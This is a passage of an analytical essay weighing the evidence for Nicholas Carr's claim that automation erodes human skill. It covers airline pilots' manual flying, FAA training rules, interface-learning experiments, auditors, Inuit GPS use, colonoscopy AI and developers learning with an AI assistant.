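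Mind-wandering was not significantly related to how accurately the pilots controlled the aircraft. But those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings when the airspeed indication failed (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following the automation lose the mental skills that it replaces. If so, complacency leads to deskilling, and the two halves of Carr's argument are more closely connected than his essay shows. But with 16 pilots, each tested once, the correlations could equally arise because some people are less attentive at everything.

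The researchers also warned that their reassuring result about hand control depends on pilots having first mastered it. All 16 pilots reported considerable practice on raw data during their early training. Airlines cannot assume the same result from pilots who get less of this practice in training. Bainbridge had a similar worry about the generation after the manual operators.

### Small errors and long flights

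Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, reached a gloomier conclusion about hand control. They had 126 randomly selected airline captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets fly an instrument approach by hand on raw data. The long-haul pilots strayed further from the ideal path, and fleet type was the strongest predictor of performance. Recent practice mattered significantly more than total flying experience or time since flight school.

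The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they measured different things. Casner's team counted errors past a threshold, so a pilot who flew the whole approach nine knots too fast would have scored as well as one who held the speed exactly. Haslbeck and Hoermann used average deviation scores, which also reflect small differences. A pilot's control can therefore become less precise without producing many errors large enough for Casner's team to count. The 747-400 is also a long-haul aircraft, so many of the pilots in the smaller study were probably long-haul pilots, the group that did worse in the larger study.

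The subtitle of *Flying the Needles* states that automation erodes these skills, but the comparison between fleets can't isolate the effect of automation. Short-haul pilots also use autopilots, but they take off and land far more often than long-haul pilots such as Bonin, who make only a few flights a month. Without an autopilot, a long-haul pilot would get hours of practice at holding an altitude but still very little at landing. The results are good evidence that skills fade without practice, but weaker evidence about how much of the fading is due to the autopilot and how much to the length of the flights.

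Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues examined the link between pilots' handling and recent flying in 2010. Casner and colleagues compare their findings on hand control to the "rustiness" in that work, with few errors large enough to matter in operation. But Ebbatson also wrote that without fairly frequent practice, manual skills "decay quite rapidly towards the fringes of 'tolerable' performance". Airspeed control was especially vulnerable, which matches the speed errors in the table above.

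The most alarming result came from a 2010 study of 30 experienced US airline pilots, which Michael Gillen reported in the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine. According to the inspector general, the pilots needed to score four out of five to meet the FAA's standard. Flying on basic instruments alone, they averaged from 2.4 for holding patterns to 3.2 for take-offs. Yet 80% of them said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. They may have scored poorly because they usually did so with the flight director on. Casner's team thought that following its commands was probably not enough to keep a pilot's instrument scan sharp. Carr's appeal for more hand flying may therefore need to be more specific, since a pilot can fly by hand every day and still rarely practise on basic instruments alone.

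Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, reviewed the literature and compiled 73 accidents and incidents from 2010 to 2024 in which crews lost control of airliners. In 41 of them, the reports cited poor manual flying, late recognition of the aircraft's state or wrong control inputs. These categories are too broad to measure deskilling, because an inattentive crew can recognise a problem late, and a startled pilot can make a wrong input, without having lost any skill. Leonidov tested no pilots, and proposed a training schedule based partly on a 30% loss of cognitive skill over four months. The review attributes that figure to Casner's team, who tested each pilot once and measured no such loss.

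### What regulators have done since

The FAA issued a binding rule in the same month as Carr's essay. In 2010, after the Colgan crash, Congress had ordered it to improve stall training. *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013) required airline pilots to practise recovering from stalls and from the action of the stick pusher in a full simulator. They also had to practise flying by hand at low speed and during arrivals and departures, and coping with unreliable airspeed. Airlines had to give remedial training to pilots who repeatedly failed, as the Colgan captain had. The FAA thought the new training would probably have mitigated the Colgan accident, and identified 11 accidents over 22 years that the training might have prevented or made less severe. It gave airlines until March 2019 to comply.

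Carr expected businesses to reject this kind of costly practice, but in this case the law required it. Occasional simulator sessions prepare pilots for rare emergencies, but they can't replace the regular practice that Haslbeck and Hoermann found to matter. Hand flying on ordinary flights remained voluntary.

The inspector general found in 2016 that the FAA had never determined whether its 2013 alert had led to more hand flying, as might have been expected from the NTSB's criticism. Of the nine randomly selected airlines the auditors visited, only two analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged hand flying in normal conditions. One of the two that discouraged it restricted it to "low-threat" environments, where its managers said their pilots rarely or never flew. A pilot who conducted tests on the FAA's behalf told the auditors that most candidates switched on the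 autopilot as soon as they could, to avoid making mistakes while being graded.

The auditors also noted that the FAA was itself reducing pilots' opportunities to practice manual flying. It had introduced more than 1,550 flight procedures that rely on automated systems, to fit more aircraft into the same airspace, and planned to add more. The auditors asked the FAA to develop standards for judging whether pilots get enough manual training. The FAA agreed and cited its 2013 rule, but the auditors did not accept this answer and left the recommendation open.

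The FAA issued a second, more specific alert in 2017, SAFO 17007, titled *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency*. The FAA now encouraged pilots to fly entire departures and arrivals by hand from time to time, and potentially whole flights, when conditions permit. It also asked airlines to allow practice with the flight director off as well as on, and listed the study by Casner's team as related guidance. The 2022 advisory circular repeats most of this advice and gives more attention to mental skills. The FAA warns in the circular that many hand-flown exercises are so familiar that they may not measure a pilot's true ability, and suggests less predictable ones, such as a visual approach from 20 miles out without the flight director, automatic thrust or guidance from controllers.

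The FAA still lists the circular as active, and a January 2026 copy of its *All Safety Alerts for Operators (SAFOs)* includes both alerts on manual flying and marks neither as cancelled. Neither the circular nor the alerts are binding. In 2013, Europe's aviation safety agency, EASA, recommended including manual exercises in recurrent training and encouraged hand flying on ordinary flights where practical. According to Leonidov, the rules still do not require manual practice more often than the annual proficiency checks.

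The FAA advises airlines not to require a minimum amount of manual flying practice, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports the requirement. The tests so far show that recent practice helps, but not how much a pilot needs.

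## The claim beyond aviation and how critics answered

Carr writes that people are increasingly "living our lives inside glass cockpits". If he is right, an accountant or a hunter who relies on software should run the same risks as a pilot. Evidence about pilots can't show this, so he cites a laboratory puzzle experiment, a study of auditors and an anthropologist's work in the Arctic.

### The river-crossing puzzle

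Carr links effort to learning through the generation effect, which psychologists first observed in vocabulary studies in the late 1970s. People who see "hot" beside "c___" and supply "cold" usually remember "cold" better than people who just read both words. Carr extends this to expertise in general, which is a large extrapolation because remembering a word is much simpler than judging a company's accounts. He supports the extrapolation with an experiment by the Dutch psychologist Christof van Nimwegen.

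Several papers from 2004 describe the experiment, including *Can more help be worse?* by van Nimwegen, van Oostendorp and Tabachneck-Schijf and the same team's *Does context sensitivity in the interface help?*. Thirty people each solved nine versions of a puzzle based on Missionaries and Cannibals. They had to move five yellow and five blue balls from one box to another, at most three at a time, without letting blue balls outnumber yellow ones. Half the participants used a program that greyed out any button that would break a rule. The other half used a program that let them press every button, but showed an error message and undid the move if it was forbidden. Carr writes that this second program "offered no assistance", but it did correct people's mistakes.

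| Average result | Buttons greyed out | No buttons greyed out |
|---|---|---|
| Dead ends reached, puzzles 1 to 3 | 12.67 | 11.40 |
| Dead ends reached, puzzles 7 to 9 | 7.73 | 1.47 |
| Knowledge test, out of 8 | 6.40 | 7.33 |
| People who identified the central rule | 9 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Eight months later: seconds to first solution | 778 | 432 |
| Eight months later: Missionaries and Cannibals puzzles solved | 1.43 | 4.14 |

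Carr reports that the people with guidance were quicker at first and that the others then overtook them. The researchers had predicted this pattern, but they found no significant difference in time or number of moves at any stage of the first session. After about four puzzles, both groups were solving them efficiently. The people without guidance seemed to reach fewer dead ends, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The difference in knowledge was clearer. Six of the 15 people with guidance could solve the puzzle but couldn't pick out the rule that made it difficult.

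Carr's most striking claim is that people who had worked without guidance finished "almost twice as quickly" eight months later. This retest involved only 14 people, seven from each group, and the claim is true only of the first puzzle they solved. The difference on that puzzle is statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts differences in the predicted direction alone. After that the groups did equally well, as they did on a similar puzzle about wolves and sheep. The unguided group did significantly better on the last task, in which everyone had eight minutes to solve the Missionaries and Cannibals puzzle as many times as they could.

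Everyone used the version without greyed-out buttons in the retest, so people who had originally worked with guidance had to get used to a different version while trying to remember the puzzle. A pilot whose autopilot disconnects is in a similar position, which makes the comparison relevant to Carr's argument, but it doesn't show that the guided group had forgotten more. Van Nimwegen and colleagues described the work as a preliminary study.

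The team's later experiments mostly agree with the first. Usability Post's *The Dark Side Of Usability* (2011) summarises van Nimwegen's 2008 work, including a more realistic task in which people scheduled speakers for a conference. People without on-screen hints thought for longer before each move, made fewer unnecessary moves and took about as long overall. They also did better on a later, similar task in a program that looked different. In *The questionable impact of an assisting interface on performance in transfer situations* (2009), van Nimwegen and van Oostendorp had people switch between guided and unguided versions, and those who lost their guidance did worst on a new task. But all these results come from one research group, and they concern people learning something new, whereas Carr's pilots had already learned to fly.

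### Auditors and accountants

Carr then argues that the same thing happens at work, citing a study by Australian researchers of three international accounting firms. Two used software that recommended business risks for an auditor to include in a client's file. The third used simpler software that gave auditors a list of possible risks to review, and they chose the relevant ones themselves. Carr writes that auditors from the third firm showed a "significantly stronger understanding" of risk.

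The study he describes is almost certainly Dowling, Leech and Moroney (2008), *Audit Support System Design and the Declarative Knowledge of Long-Term Users*. The researchers asked auditors to list, without their software, the main business risks in an industry they knew. Auditors whose usual software gave less support listed more of the relevant risks. This tests declarative knowledge, meaning facts a person can state, and an auditor could do well on it without being good at judging a particular client. The simpler software may also have given its users an advantage by regularly showing them lists of risks.

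Each firm had chosen its own software, so the researchers didn't control which kind an auditor used. Firms also differ in whom they hire, how they train staff and what clients they have. With only three firms, any of these differences could explain the result. Dowling and colleagues call the study exploratory and its evidence preliminary, but Carr leaves out both cautions.

Another experiment provides better evidence that computer help can reduce learning. *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022) describes how McCall and colleagues taught one group of management accountants with a computerised knowledge system and another with printed materials. The computer group did better on projects during the training. When both groups took a test several weeks later without any materials, the computer group remembered less and performed worse. This is close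 to the pattern Carr claimed for the puzzle, and the task was much more like professional work.

Evidence that experienced workers lose a skill they already have is harder to collect, because researchers need to follow people for years. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied an accounting firm whose staff had relied for years on software that automated one of their processes. When the firm replaced it with a less automated program, the accountants found they could no longer carry out the process. They and their managers may not have noticed the decline while the old software was working. The case shows deskilling in an ordinary office, as Carr predicted, but the researchers chose this firm because its staff had lost the skill, so it can't show how often this happens.

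Carr expected businesses to put productivity ahead of expertise. In a 2025 qualitative study, Seethamraju and Hecimovic found that audit firms were preparing for the risk that AI would erode auditors' skills, for example by controlling how staff used the tools and giving junior auditors extra training. The firms' own accounts are weak evidence that these measures work, but they suggest that some employers see lost expertise as a business risk.

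### Inuit hunters

Carr's last example comes from Igloolik, an island in northern Canada, where hunters traditionally found their way by reading winds, snowdrifts, stars and tides. The anthropologist Claudio Aporta, who had studied Inuit hunters for more than 15 years, reported that younger hunters were relying on GPS and that wayfinding skills and people's feel for the land were declining. Carr adds that reports of serious accidents have spread, some involving hunters who followed GPS routes onto thin ice. He gives no accident figures, and hunters must have died using the old methods too. Aporta's fieldwork is good evidence that the hunters' practices changed, but it doesn't establish whether hunting became more dangerous.

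### Replies to the essay

Alan Jacobs, a humanities scholar, responded on the website of The New Atlantis soon after the essay appeared. He admired it but wasn't sure he agreed. He suggested that the way to make flying safer might be to improve the machines instead of keeping people in practice. The fault in the Buffalo crash might then lie in software that handed control back to the pilots. Andrew McAfee, who wrote a book with Erik Brynjolfsson that Carr cites on the speed of computerisation, also held that more automation was the answer.

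The two crashes support this reply more than Carr acknowledges. An autothrottle might have kept the Colgan aircraft from slowing, and a computer could have made the few simple corrections the Airbus needed at first. In both cases, engineers could reasonably conclude that the automation did too little.

Carr had anticipated the argument. He quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who thought that human pilots "should not be flying planes in the long run", and the investor Vinod Khosla, who expected software to replace many doctors. Carr answers that no machine is infallible. Complex systems have more ways to fail, their faults are harder to find, and even a perfect machine would have to work in an imperfect world. All this is true, but it doesn't show that people make the system safer. A machine that sometimes fails could still cause fewer deaths than one that leaves its hardest problems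 to a startled pilot. Which is safer depends on how often each arrangement fails, and Carr doesn't compare them.

European regulators have since had to consider a modest version of the proposal, in which one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other rests. A study for EASA concluded in 2025 that nobody could yet sufficiently demonstrate that this would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. The finding favours Carr's view for aircraft now in service, but it doesn't rule out Kelly's prediction, which was about the long run.

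Jacobs also objected to Carr's claim that automation deprives people of understanding. Jacobs had just moved to Waco, Texas, and was learning about the town by trying different routes to work. A self-driving car would end that, but he might learn more by looking out of its window at the neighbourhoods. Or he might spend the journey in prayer and become a better teacher. He concluded that he couldn't judge what a person loses through automation without knowing what that person would do with the freedom gained.

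This is a good objection to any general claim that automation makes life poorer. It is weaker for pilots and factory operators, because automation that needs a supervisor doesn't free the supervisor's time. Carr's complaint is strongest for these half-automated jobs, in which people give up the interesting work but still have to stay and watch.

### Replies to The Glass Cage

The book gave critics more to dispute. *The Technophobe's Dilemma* (2014), a review published by the Connected Learning Alliance, accused Carr of playing down evidence that automation had made flying safer. In the book, Carr acknowledges the improvement but immediately calls it a "sunny story" with a "dark footnote" and turns to accidents in which automation played a part.

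The reviewer also found a mistake in Carr's figures. Carr writes that 153 of the more than seven billion people who boarded US commercial flights from 2002 to 2011 died, and gives the rate as two deaths per million passengers. The correct rate is about two per 100 million. From 1962 to 1971, 1,696 of 1.3 billion passengers died, or about 130 per 100 million, but Carr gives 133 per million. Both of his rates are about a hundred times too high, so the comparison between them is roughly right. The reviewer calls the improvement "tenfold", but the death rate fell about sixtyfold.

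These figures limit how much harm deskilling can have done. Even if it had caused every one of those 153 deaths, it would have killed about two people for every 100 million boardings. About a third of the deaths, 50 in all, came from the Colgan crash alone. The figures don't prove that automation made flying safer, since aircraft design, training and air traffic control also improved. They also don't show that pilots kept their skills, because other improvements could have outweighed a decline.

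The reviewer's other main criticism was that Carr treats computers as a threat to human nature while accepting older machines that changed people's lives far more. Aeroplanes are barely a century old, so it seems odd to treat a pilot's feel for the controls as part of who we are. Carr's preferred remedies, such as programs that periodically return control to the operator, would also require more complex software.

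Jacobs largely defended the book in *The View from the Glass Cage* (2015). He thought a return to full-time human piloting would almost certainly cause more deaths than it prevented, and he didn't believe Carr seriously doubted this. He also asked how far back anyone would want to go, since the first pilots flew without even an altimeter. But he accepted Carr's point that difficult skills can be worth having for their own sake. Even if GPS makes Inuit hunters considerably safer, they may lose the satisfaction of hard-won knowledge and the bonds that form when one generation teaches the next.

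The New Atlantis also published a favourable review describing Carr as a philosopher of technology. The reviewers argued that critics who cited the safety record had missed his point about how automation changes the relation between pilot and plane. Their argument defends the part of the book about meaningful work. But Carr opens both the essay and the book with warnings about flight safety, so critics were entitled to check those warnings against the safety record.

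### Newer evidence from medicine and programming

The best-known recent test of deskilling outside aviation is a study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark possible growths live on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) asked whether doctors who had become used to this help did worse without it. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

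The study covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 examinations done without AI, or 22.4%. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls this an early signal and notes that changes over time, seasonal differences or a different mix of patients could still explain it.

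Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time for an experienced specialist to forget what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have got used to relying on the software to flag adenomas, and searched less carefully when it was off. That would be closer to complacency than to deskilling, and a reminder to search actively might correct it faster than retraining. The study couldn't distinguish the two because it recorded only what the doctors found, not how they searched.

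In more than 17,000 colonoscopies analysed in *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* (2026), doctors found adenomas in 29.5% of examinations with AI and 27.3% without it. The additional adenomas were mainly very small, and AI made no significant difference to the detection of advanced adenomas. A hospital that uses AI for every examination might therefore find slightly more adenomas overall, but one that uses it for only some could find fewer if the Polish result holds.

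A smaller Polish study suggests the opposite for beginners. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later, independent examinations than doctors who had trained conventionally. The study included only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could account for the result. But this kind of software plausibly teaches as well as assists, since it shows trainees growths that they would have missed. A greyed-out button doesn't show users why a move is wrong.

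Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested Carr's claim about learning more directly in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. The developers with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, against 67% for the others, and didn't finish the task significantly faster. Those who handed over the coding learned little, while some who asked the assistant for explanations learned about as much as people without it. The random assignment makes this stronger evidence than the auditor study, but the quiz came straight after the task, so it didn't measure what people would remember months later.

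Carr applied his argument to students in a 2025 essay, *The Myth of Automated Learning*. He worried less that they would use AI to cheat than that they would fail to learn. The experiments with accountants and programmers support this concern better than anything in his 2013 essay supported his claim about experienced pilots. They also suggest a remedy he had already proposed for software in general, which is to design it so that the user still has to do the difficult part.
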